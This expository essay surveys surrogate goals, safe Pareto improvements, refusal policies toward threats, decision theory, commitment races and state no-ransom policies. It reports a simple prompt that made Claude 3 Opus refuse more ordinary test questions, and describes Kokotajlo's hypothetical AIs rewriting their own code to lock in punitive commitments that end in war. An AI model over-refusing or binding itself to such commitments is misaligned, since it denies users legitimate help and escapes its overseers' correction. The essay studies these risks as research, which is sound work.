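Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals can't put probabilities on what their delegates will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers parties that do assign such probabilities and act on them. Each party submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before choosing an action.

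In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may think the other's assistant will probably give way to a firm demand, so both insist on their favourite slot and get 0.

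A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both sides have proposed the same improvement, it carries out that improvement. Otherwise it does what the original program would have done. Here the assistants could keep their original demands but meet in the third slot whenever those demands clash.

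DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party expects to do at least as well with some program of this kind as without one. The main condition is that the party must be certain that nobody will treat its program more harshly just because the program allows renegotiation.

The parties still have to agree on which improvement to make, so the original bargaining problem could recur. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, each party is then willing to accept a fallback that gives each side at least its lowest payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing. In the meeting example, this guarantees each principal a payoff of 1. A party risks little by offering this fallback, because its opponent gets no more from it than it would have by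 giving in completely.

Changing delegates' instructions in this way could encourage threats. In the button example, nothing is wasted if nobody makes a threat or if the target pays $1,000. Across these two outcomes, the worst result for the target is losing $1,000, and the worst for the threatener is gaining nothing. The two could reach this fallback after a refusal if the target destroyed $1,000 of its own money and the threatener left the button alone. The target would lose $1,000 instead of $10,000, but the threatener would save the $500 it costs to press the button. A refused threat would then cost the threatener nothing, so threatening would be worthwhile against any target with the slightest chance of yielding. The theorem doesn't rule out an increase in threats, because it compares programs while holding each party's beliefs about the others fixed. A surrogate goal avoids this problem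 because the threatener still has to burn $500.

### How often such improvements exist

In the Demand Game, the countries can quarrel without armies. Many conflicts have no such harmless substitute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study ways to construct one. In a *token game*, the delegates write meaningless symbols on paper and reveal them simultaneously, and a binding agreement fixes what everyone will then do. The delegates don't need false payoffs, because the agreement attaches real consequences to the symbols. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), looks for improvements that use commitments the other side can verify afterwards.

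Sauerberg and Oesterheld add side payments to the agreement. In one of their examples, a version of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or swerve, and both get −9 if both dare. The second player can also concede, which no sensible player would choose but which produces the largest total payoff. The agreement can use that option and have the first player share the resulting payoff. Every original payoff *v* then becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The worst outcome improves from −9 to −2 for each player, and because the formula only rescales the original payoffs, the players have no reason to play differently.

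To find out how common such opportunities are, they generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments allowed improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments can also shift gains from one player to the other, which tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to choose.

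One of their theorems implies that even token games with payments can't help in the button example. The outcome where nobody makes a threat and the one where the target pays already waste nothing, so any improvement must leave both unchanged. The new payoffs must also be a rescaled version of the old ones, so keeping these two fixed keeps the rest fixed too, and the executed threat stays as bad as it was. A surrogate goal avoids this only by giving the delegate payoffs that don't match the principal's.

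Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest bringing in an outsider. The two sides agree that nobody will press the button. Instead, if their tokens come out as a refused threat, the target will pay the outsider $10,000 and the threatener will pay the outsider $500, so both have as much reason to avoid that outcome as before. If a threat is certain and the target yields half the time, the right to receive these payments is worth $5,250, and the two sides can sell it in advance and split the price. This replaces a wasteful loss with a transfer of money, but it also pays the threatener $2,625 for signing, which seems unwise because it could encourage people to build a button.

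### Whether others would bargain differently

All these schemes are supposed to make conflict less harmful while everyone bargains as if it were as harmful as before. Vojta Kovarik doubts that people would keep bargaining that way. His *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021) is one of six works that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists as devoted entirely to the idea.

Kovarik's example is a caravan that bandits might rob. The caravan's owner promises that the guards will treat toy guns exactly like real ones, surrendering just as often and playing dead if hit. Bandits can then use toy guns, and nobody dies when a robbery goes wrong. But once most bandits carry toy guns, resisting carries little risk, so owners are tempted to send out caravans that always resist. Owners who do so will outcompete those who don't. Bandits who expect this will go back to real guns. Kovarik thinks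 surrogate goals will work in some settings and fail in others, and that on the whole they will achieve little that people couldn't achieve with contracts and some openness about their intentions.

In the standard example, as with the platinum sphere, a surrogate goal cuts the expected loss from $5,500 to $500 when the delegate yields half the time. A delegate that secretly refused every harmless threat would reduce the loss to zero, but a threatener that found out would threaten the real money again, which would bring back the $5,500 loss. Cheating therefore lowers the expected loss if the chance of discovery is below one in eleven. A principal that can quietly adjust its delegate between encounters has much more to gain from cheating than one whose instructions are open to inspection.

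Oesterheld replied that he and the others working on the idea already knew about this problem, and he accepted that it could be serious. In a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes in its research agenda, he says it would be a problem if he planned to hand over his affairs in 20 years to an AI with a surrogate goal and let that knowledge influence his decisions until then, including how he trained the AI. But he thinks cases without the problem are easy to find. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new ones. And if two parties send lawyers to a single meeting and sign contracts to pay them only according to the altered game, each lawyer will ignore a client who begs them never to give in.

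He admitted that a client might choose a more aggressive lawyer in the first place, though he doubted that clients could easily tell which lawyers were aggressive. Kovarik suspected that people are better at judging this than they realize, but agreed that the scheme has a better chance in one-off encounters. Another participant thought a caravan could promise not to become more stubborn, and build a reputation as the one that bandits can safely rob with toy guns. Kovarik answered that bandits can check whether a caravan accepts toy guns, but not whether it resists more than it would have if nobody had thought of the idea.

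I think Kovarik is right about caravans and Oesterheld about lawyers.

A caravan's owner decides how stubborn the delegate will be after hearing about toy guns, and has nothing to fear from them, whereas a lawyer is the delegate and decides during the negotiation, with their own pay at stake.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda proposes two ways to make the requirement precise. *Participation independence* means that a party makes the same demands as it would if its opponent had declined to take part in the scheme. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that its opponent would decline. Someone who demands 60% of a disputed resource whether or not the opponent takes part meets the first condition, but they fail the second if they would have demanded only 50% had they known that the opponent would decline. A caravan that resists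 all guns because its owner expects toy ones also fails the second condition. The agenda leaves open which condition opponents would insist on.

This also explains why surrogate goals may need to come before any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already minds the harmless threat has a reason to avoid reckless demands that a principal who doesn't mind it lacks. The center wants to find out whether a principal could reassure others just by giving its AI a surrogate goal and leaving every bargaining decision to it. Others would then need to verify only the AI's goal, not how it would have behaved without the scheme.

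Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification for his theory, which is that a safe Pareto improvement is better than the default instructions, but some quite different instruction might be better than both. For example, if a delegate yields to half of all threats, giving it a surrogate goal helps, but the proof doesn't show that this is better than telling the delegate never to yield.

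### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiments on surrogate goals in April 2026. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

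The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in, and compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples, so that it learns to answer surrogate threats as it would have answered the ordinary ones.
- **The three-step method** divides the task into separate conversations. In the first, the model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat in a second conversation. In a third, it responds to the rewritten scenario.
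- **Three steps with a fine-tuned translator** is the same, except that the model has extra training for the rewriting step.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. In the third step, the model sees only what looks like an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, its response must match its usual behaviour. The model never needs to dread burning money, so this comes close to changing an agent's responses while leaving its values alone.

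A good method should also leave other behaviour unchanged. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. In some of these, a bush fire "threatens" a house with cash inside. An agent that applied its surrogate goal too broadly might waste its principal's resources preventing such fires or campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

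| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Effect on responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour without threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Substantial | Just over 5% if the model reasons first, over 10% if not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | None detected | About 9% |
| Three-step method | Close second | None detected | 1–5%, depending on the model |

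The percentages are rough conversions from average squared differences. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, but it changed behaviour outside threats more than a simple prompt did when the model reasoned first. The three-step method has an advantage here because it leaves a scenario unaltered if the model detects no surrogate threat.

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some unrelated standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Fine-tuning also worked better with training examples from the model itself than with examples from the more capable GPT-4.

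These results show that fairly simple methods can produce the intended behaviour under favourable conditions. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all date from early 2024 or before. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers also had to create the behaviour they wanted to preserve. In early trials, some models tended never to give in, which would have made matching trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. The final prompts therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones, with examples of each. The experiments show that a method can extend this behaviour to surrogate threats, but not that the behaviour was sensible.

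More importantly, the tests had no real adversary to choose between the two threats, check whether the agent had a surrogate goal, or try to word a threat so that the first step would miss it. The models could only give in or refuse. A real target might answer a smear campaign with its own advertising, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

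Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments from November 2026 used random games and no language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test current models, first in conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents that can appoint their own delegates. It wants to see whether models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and whether they come up with such improvements when one would clearly help. Its researchers have found informally that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. This weakness may matter less for the three-step method, which only requires a model to recognize one kind of threat and rewrite it as another.

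## Refusing to give in as a rule of decision

A *refusal policy* is a standing rule of not yielding to threats, or of yielding too rarely to make threats worthwhile. A delegate instructed never to yield does not need a surrogate goal, as long as threateners know about the instructions and do not threaten it. A target can adopt the same rule for itself. It still cares about the threatened harm as much as before, and changes only how it makes decisions based on its values.

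Such a rule is easier to adopt than to keep. A target that decides case by case will give in whenever it thinks the threatener is likely enough to follow through, even if it had resolved to refuse, and threateners who foresee this will threaten it. Two closely related theories of rational choice imply that the target should often refuse even after receiving a threat.

### Functional decision theory

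According to causal decision theory, one of the two standard decision theories, an agent should choose the act it expects to have the best effects. Once a threat has been made, the target's response cannot change the fact that it was made, so a target following this theory gives in.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the fact that others may be able to predict what an agent will do. They treat the agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function. Anyone who predicts the agent well must have an accurate model of that function, and the model and the agent will produce the same output for the same reason that two working calculators give the same answer to a sum. The agent should therefore choose the output that leads to the best outcome, counting its influence on everyone who predicts the agent.

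One example is a game between an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and reason identically. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of causal decision theory defects, because that earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. A follower of functional decision theory realizes that both will reach the same conclusion, so she cooperates and they each get $1,000,000.

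A threatener who can predict the target is in a similar position to the twin. In a case called mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it's running. To avoid that loss, she starts the program only if she predicts the target will pay.

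A follower of causal decision theory who receives the blackmailer's letter pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she sends the letter. A follower of functional decision theory compares two rules. If her rule is to pay, she gets the letter and loses $1,000, but if her rule is to refuse, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends it. She therefore refuses, and would refuse even if she received the letter.

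Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, before any letter came, followers of causal decision theory would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse. Followers of functional decision theory don't need to bind themselves, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a forum post, had already proposed a similar idea, which became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a formal version. Before looking at any evidence, the agent considers every possible rule *f* for turning observations into actions. It gives each rule the score

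EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of a history if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how good that history is. The agent chooses the rule with the highest score. When it observes something, it looks up what the rule says to do.

Dai illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a rule of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays. An agent that refuses a threat likewise accepts a loss in the case that has come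 up because its rule does well across all the cases that could have come up.

The two theories mostly agree about threats. Yudkowsky and Soares even prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and as far as they can tell, this matters only when several agents interact.

### How accurate the threatener has to be

Neither theory recommends refusing in all circumstances. Let *e* be the chance that a threatener mistakes a target that refuses for one that pays, and so threatens it. A target that always pays loses *D*, while one that always refuses expects to lose *eH*. Refusing is better when

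*e* < *D*/*H*.

In mechanical blackmail, the limit on the blackmailer's error rate is 0.1%. At 0.09%, a refuser expects to lose $900, so Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing, even when the recipient knows that the blackmailer sent her letter by mistake. Above 0.1%, they recommend paying. In the button example, the limit is one in ten.

The limit falls as the harm gets worse. If the target minded the button as much as losing $1,000,000, a refusal policy would beat paying only if fewer than one threatener in a thousand made a mistake. A civilization would therefore have the weakest case for refusing when it faced the worst harms, unless the demands were also large. Repeated demands strengthen the case for refusal. If a target that pays can expect ten demands and one that refuses risks only a single executed threat, the limit is ten times as high.

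The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal, objects to this reasoning in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, because it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also notes that whether refusers do better depends on who is being compared. Those who pay do better among people who have already been threatened, but known refusers may do better among people in general because they receive fewer threats.

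Schwarz also objects, on technical grounds, that there are no good models of how to reason from an impossible supposition. To compare two outputs of a mathematical function, the agent has to suppose that the function gives an answer it doesn't give, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that how to reason from such suppositions is an open problem.

A civilization that has not yet received a threat can set much of this dispute aside if it can bind itself to refuse and threateners will know that it has, because even causal decision theory may then recommend that it bind itself. The dispute matters more if the civilization can't bind itself, because it then needs a reason to keep refusing once the threat has come. Schwarz would supply that reason by giving the agent enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to giving in, but this changes the agent's values.

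### Yielding some of the time

A target can give in some of the time and still make threats unprofitable. In the standard example, a threatener breaks even if the target gives in one third of the time, which is *c*/(*c* + *D*). Threatening a target that gives in 33% of the time therefore loses the threatener $5 on average. If someone threatens that target anyway, the target's expected loss is $7,030, compared with $10,000 if it never gave in.

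Mikhail Samin's forum post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends rules of this kind. Samin takes the idea from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky in which children learn to divide sweets, and traces part of it to a post Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

Samin begins with an ultimatum game over $10. Suppose the responder considers an even split fair, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 an even split would have brought. The responder accepts a $1 offer slightly less than 5/9 of the time. One commenter had thought of a simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but the responder would reject a $4 offer 60% of the time instead of about 17%.

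The same reasoning applies to Chicken. In Samin's version, a driver who refuses to swerve gains 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each driver.

These rules are all instances of one formula. Let *G* be what the threatener gains if the target yields, *L* what it loses if the target refuses, and *F* what it would get from a fair outcome. Making the threat is worse for it than the fair outcome as long as

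*p* < (*F* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

| Case | *G* | *L* | *F* | Target can yield up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard button | $1,000 | $500 | $0 | 33% |
| Button that costs $5 to press | $1,000 | $5 | $0 | 0.5% |
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | $6 | $0 | $5 | 83% |
| Chicken | 5 | 100 | 2 | 97% |

In Chicken, a crash is so bad for the threatener that the target can swerve nearly every time and still make it unprofitable to threaten one. But when a threat to create something the target disvalues costs only $5 to carry out, the target has to refuse almost every time to make the threat unprofitable.

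The target also needs to know the threatener's costs. If the target yields a third of the time because it assumes that pressing the button costs the threatener $500, but the real cost is $100, each threat earns the threatener about $267 on average. Samin advises yielding only as often as is certain to be safe, and never yielding to a threatener whose payoffs are unknown.

Commenters raised several problems with the post, including one about repeated offers. A proposer dividing 12 sweets with a responder could offer 1, then 2 if the responder refuses, and so on, and would never end up with less than half. The responder could commit to rejecting every later offer that was unfair. But in the $10 game, a proposer could then offer $1, which the responder would accept about half the time, and offer an even split if refused, for an average of about $7. Samin suggested turning down all the early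 offers, explaining the policy, and using chance only for the final one. The commenter replied that people sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as a deal elsewhere falling through, and that the responder can't always tell these from tactics.

Another commenter asked whether anyone could derive Samin's results from a formal theory. Someone recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party that this was an open problem.

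### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A target that refuses all threats needs to recognize them. One of Samin's readers warned that someone who applied the policy carelessly might ignore a bank's warning that it would repossess their house unless they paid the mortgage. The bank isn't making a threat, because repossession is in its own interest if the borrower stops paying. To apply Elhauge's test, the target has to work out what the other party would have done if nobody could make threats, which the target never observes.

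A target can lose by mistaking bargaining for extortion or extortion for bargaining. If a seller's final price is $900 for something worth $1,000 to the buyer, a buyer who refuses the price as extortion gives up a $100 gain. A target that mistakes extortion for bargaining attracts more extortion. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that giving in encourages others to try it, whereas successful bargaining gives nobody a reason to do harm. Miller and colleagues note that an AI that gives itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers might still want to bribe some of its enemies to become allies, and that it would be hard to define blackmail in a way that allowed this.

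A threat doesn't have to involve a punishment. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, analyse an extortionist who promises to reward someone else. For example, an outsider might tell a shopkeeper to pay a fee, or else he will pay the shop across the road to cut its prices. He would only be giving money away, but his only reason to do so is to make the shopkeeper pay, so this is a threat by Elhauge's test, and a rule that covered only punishments would miss it.

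The refusal policy can itself look like a threat. A responder who announces she will reject any offer below half is saying she will hurt both players unless the proposer complies. Samin's formula addresses this because it applies to both threats and hard bargains, but it requires a value for *F*, the threatener's fair payoff. In the button example, *F* is zero because the threatener has no claim to the target's money. If the $1,000 were a disputed debt and the target thought $400 of it was owed, the target could give in up to 60% of the time. The two sides may disagree about *F*, just as the Americans and Soviets disagreed about what was normal in Cuba.

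### Bargaining solutions that reward or resist threats

Theories of bargaining offer ways to calculate a fair outcome, but some of them reward the power to do harm. The mathematician John Nash proposed one such solution in 1953, which Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain and extend to larger groups. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations fail. The parties then cooperate to produce the largest possible total, and share equally whatever they gain over that fallback. When they can pay each other, the results are

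½*s* + ½*δ* and ½*s* − ½*δ*,

where *s* is the largest total and *δ* measures the first party's advantage when each party tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible.

In the standard example, the two parties have $20,000 between them. Pressing the button would leave the threatener with $9,500 and the target with nothing, so *δ* is $9,500. The threatener therefore gets $14,750 and the target gets $5,250. Having the button is worth $4,750 to the threatener, even though nobody presses it.

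Kohlberg and Neyman argue that a method for valuing each side's position has to take threats into account, even those that standard equilibrium analysis would dismiss as not credible. They use their method, for example, to value a public official's power to grant building permits. But when a target is deciding what to concede, a standard that rewards threats also rewards acquiring the means to make them.

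The *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction") is one of the standards of fairness that Samin suggests people might use, and it is meant to resist threats. With two parties, it averages the results of letting each go first. The party that goes first chooses an action and can claim the largest total then available, minus what the other party could get by acting purely in its own interest. If the threatener goes first and leaves the button alone, it can claim $20,000 − $10,000 = $10,000. If it presses the button, it can claim only $9,500 − $0 = $9,500, because pressing reduces the total by $10,500 but reduces what the target could get alone by only $10,000.

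| Cost of pressing the button | What the button is worth under Nash's solution | What it is worth under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $4,750 | $0 |
| $5,000 | $2,500 | $0 |
| −$200 (the threatener enjoys it) | $5,100 | $200 |

In the last row, the target pays the threatener $200 to give up something the threatener would actually have enjoyed, and pays nothing extra for the threatener's power to do harm.

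The ROSE value is less effective against harm that depends on what the target does. A threatener can still gain by building a device that punishes every response except the one it wants, although the gain is limited by how much it benefits from that response and doesn't grow with the target's suffering. A threatener that would do better under Nash's solution also has no reason to accept the ROSE value just because the target considers it fair.

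Ray and Vohra (2024) study a milder kind of threat, in which some of the parties could break away and make their own deal. In their solution, any agreement must give a group at least what it could get on its own, but that amount isn't the starting point for dividing the gains. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and one of them could get $30 elsewhere. If the $30 were the starting point, she would get that plus half of the remaining $70, or $65. In Ray and Vohra's solution she gets $50, because an even split already gives her more than $30.

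### Threateners that refusal does not deter

A refusal policy works by making threats unprofitable, so it fails against threateners who would make the threat anyway. Some may have committed to a threat before learning about the policy. Samin compares such a threatener to a stone with "Threat" written on it, which behaves the same way whatever the target does. Samin would refuse the stone like any other threatener, because if targets gave in to stones, people would turn themselves into stones or send one in their place. A commenter suggested companies already do something similar when they have customers deal with staff who have no authority to negotiate.

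Another commenter objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder. Samin agrees if the boulder is rolling down the hill by chance, but would not swerve if someone had created it because they expected drivers to swerve. To apply this distinction, the target has to know how the threatener came to be the way it is. If it can't tell, the earlier arithmetic applies. In the standard example, refusing is better than giving in to one demand only if fewer than one in ten potential threateners will threaten the target regardless of whether it would give in.

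A more fundamental objection is that the threatener has as much reason to ignore the target's policy as the target has to ignore the threatener's commitments. The commenter who raised it allowed that some factors might favour targets, such as their ability to cooperate with each other, but thought that others could favour threateners.

Other threateners don't believe that the target will refuse. They may have heard many vows to refuse from people who later paid, which is one reason the record of governments that refuse to pay ransoms is relevant. Yielding occasionally makes these mistakes less harmful to the target. In the standard example with one potential threatener, a target that never yields does better than one that always yields if fewer than one threatener in ten misjudges it. For a target that yields just under a third of the time, that threshold rises to about one in seven.

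Finally, some threateners may enjoy the harm. If pressing the button is worth $200 to the threatener, it gains from doing so even if the target never yields. It would press the button even if it couldn't make demands, so by Elhauge's test it isn't making a threat. The target could reasonably pay it a little over $200 to stop. But if targets pay people who enjoy causing harm, others have a reason to acquire that taste or pretend to have it. Samin would refuse anyone who had changed themselves for this purpose, which again requires knowing their history.

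### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats no matter how those threats arose. Whichever agent commits first can largely control what the others do.

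An agent commits "first" here if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. An agent that studies its rival carefully may find out that the rival has already committed and decide that it had better give way, when it might have done better to commit without checking.

Adopting a refusal policy is also a move in this race. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once, so an agent has to decide how long to think before doing it. In his example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

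These AIs punish as well as refuse. If they used Samin's rule instead, they would lose relatively little from a small disagreement about fairness. For example, if one considers $6 out of $10 its fair share and the other considers an even split fair, they would fail to agree about one time in six. Another of Samin's commenters warned that real negotiations involve many more issues than one sum of money, and that the losses there could be almost as bad as if neither side ever gave in.

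Kokotajlo argues that even highly intelligent AIs could fail to foresee such a war, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought everything through. They might also be able to make binding commitments far more easily than people can, by changing their own code. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda likewise says that commitments could help AIs cooperate but could also lock them into incompatible demands.

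Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious danger, but attempts to dismiss them have run into problems. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist the other side's influence by committing before it simulates that side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposed solution would keep small clashes from becoming disasters. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would more often fail to coordinate.

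### When a threat is carried out anyway

A refusal policy reduces the number of threats but not the harm from those that are carried out. Suppose a target in the standard example meets 1,000 potential threateners, of whom 5% wrongly expect the target to pay. It would lose $1,000,000 if it always paid, whereas if it always refused, it would receive 50 threats and lose $500,000.

But money the target paid would still exist in someone else's hands, whereas the 50 executed threats destroy $500,000 of its money and cost the threateners another $25,000. If the harm is suffering, 50 threateners cause it if the target refuses, and none do if it pays. The target may still be right to refuse, since it can use the resources it keeps to do good, and later threateners may learn from the first 50. But the people or animals who suffer in those 50 cases bear most of the policy's harm.

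A surrogate goal could reduce that harm. If the target refused threats to make platinum spheres as firmly as any others, and threateners still chose that threat, those 50 mistakes would produce 50 harmless spheres.

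## States that refuse to pay ransoms

Some governments have said for decades that they will not pay to free hostages. Their record is the nearest thing to a test of whether threateners leave alone those known to refuse, and it gives some idea of how many threats are carried out under such a policy.

Kidnapping for ransom fits the model fairly well. *D* is the ransom, *c* is what the kidnappers lose on a hostage nobody ransoms, and *H* is the harm to the hostage. The main difference is that the state decides whether to refuse, but the hostage suffers if it does.

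### The rules

*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the American policy to a handful of incidents. Jenkins began studying hostage cases for the research organization RAND in the early 1970s and later helped companies and churches deal with kidnappers. When Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, the United States held that Brazil should do whatever it took to free him, and Brazil released 15 prisoners. The guerrillas then kidnapped other diplomats, and by the time they took the Swiss ambassador at the end of 1970, the ransom had risen to 70 prisoners.

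In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about the demands, he answered that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this and killed two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later. Refusing to give in to such demands became general American policy.

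The policy binds only the American government, which has usually let families, employers and other governments pay for the release of Americans. But officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could face prosecution for paying. In June 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families, and a new directive set up a unit to coordinate hostage recovery and appointed someone to work with relatives. The revised policy also made clear that officials could talk to kidnappers, though the government itself still would not pay.

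In January 2014 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2133, which calls on states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions. It does not expressly prohibit payment. France voted for it and paid the Islamic State (ISIS) that same year, according to *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study by the Washington think tank New America.

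Italy had already tried a stricter approach with a 1991 law under which prosecutors freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and close relatives, so that the family cannot raise the money. In principle this protects a family better than a vow to refuse, because it can deter kidnappers who doubt the family's resolve, as long as they believe it can't pay. But relatives can borrow from friends or avoid telling the police. Jenkins thinks that ransom bans in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect. Kidnappings in Italy became rarer in the 1990s, but they had been declining since the late 1970s, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed.

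### Whether refusal deters kidnappers

The best evidence that it does comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which tests whether kidnappings become more frequent after terrorists get what they ask for. Its statistical model treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an underlying rate, and lets that rate change at dates estimated from the data. The paper applies the model to three overlapping groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten "concessionaires" with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

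One study found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. Jenkins reports that the study also concludes that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% rise in their kidnapping rate by refusing to pay ransoms. Americans could remain the most frequent victims even if this is correct, because the 87% is an estimate of kidnappings that did not happen.

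Jenkins also gives the study's figures on how often terrorists obtained a concession:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten "concessionaire" countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

These figures are closer together than the countries' reputations would suggest. The countries known for refusing still had concessions in about one case in ten, sometimes because somebody else made them, and the countries known for paying had them in about one case in four. In the model, a gang that demands $1 million and collects it at these rates profits from American hostages as long as each refusal costs it less than about $120,000. For hostages from the countries known for paying, the threshold is about $312,000. A gang whose cost per refusal is below the lower threshold has reason to kidnap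 people from both groups, though it earns more from the second.

Jenkins doubts that the American policy deters much. A worldwide database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans by terrorists or suspected terrorists between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, when the policy began, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the following decade. An average of about eight a year is too few to show the policy's effect with any confidence. Jenkins also finds no clear relationship between countries' policies and kidnappings in the 1970s. Brazil made concessions and Uruguay refused, but kidnappings continued in both countries and had declined in both by the middle of the decade.

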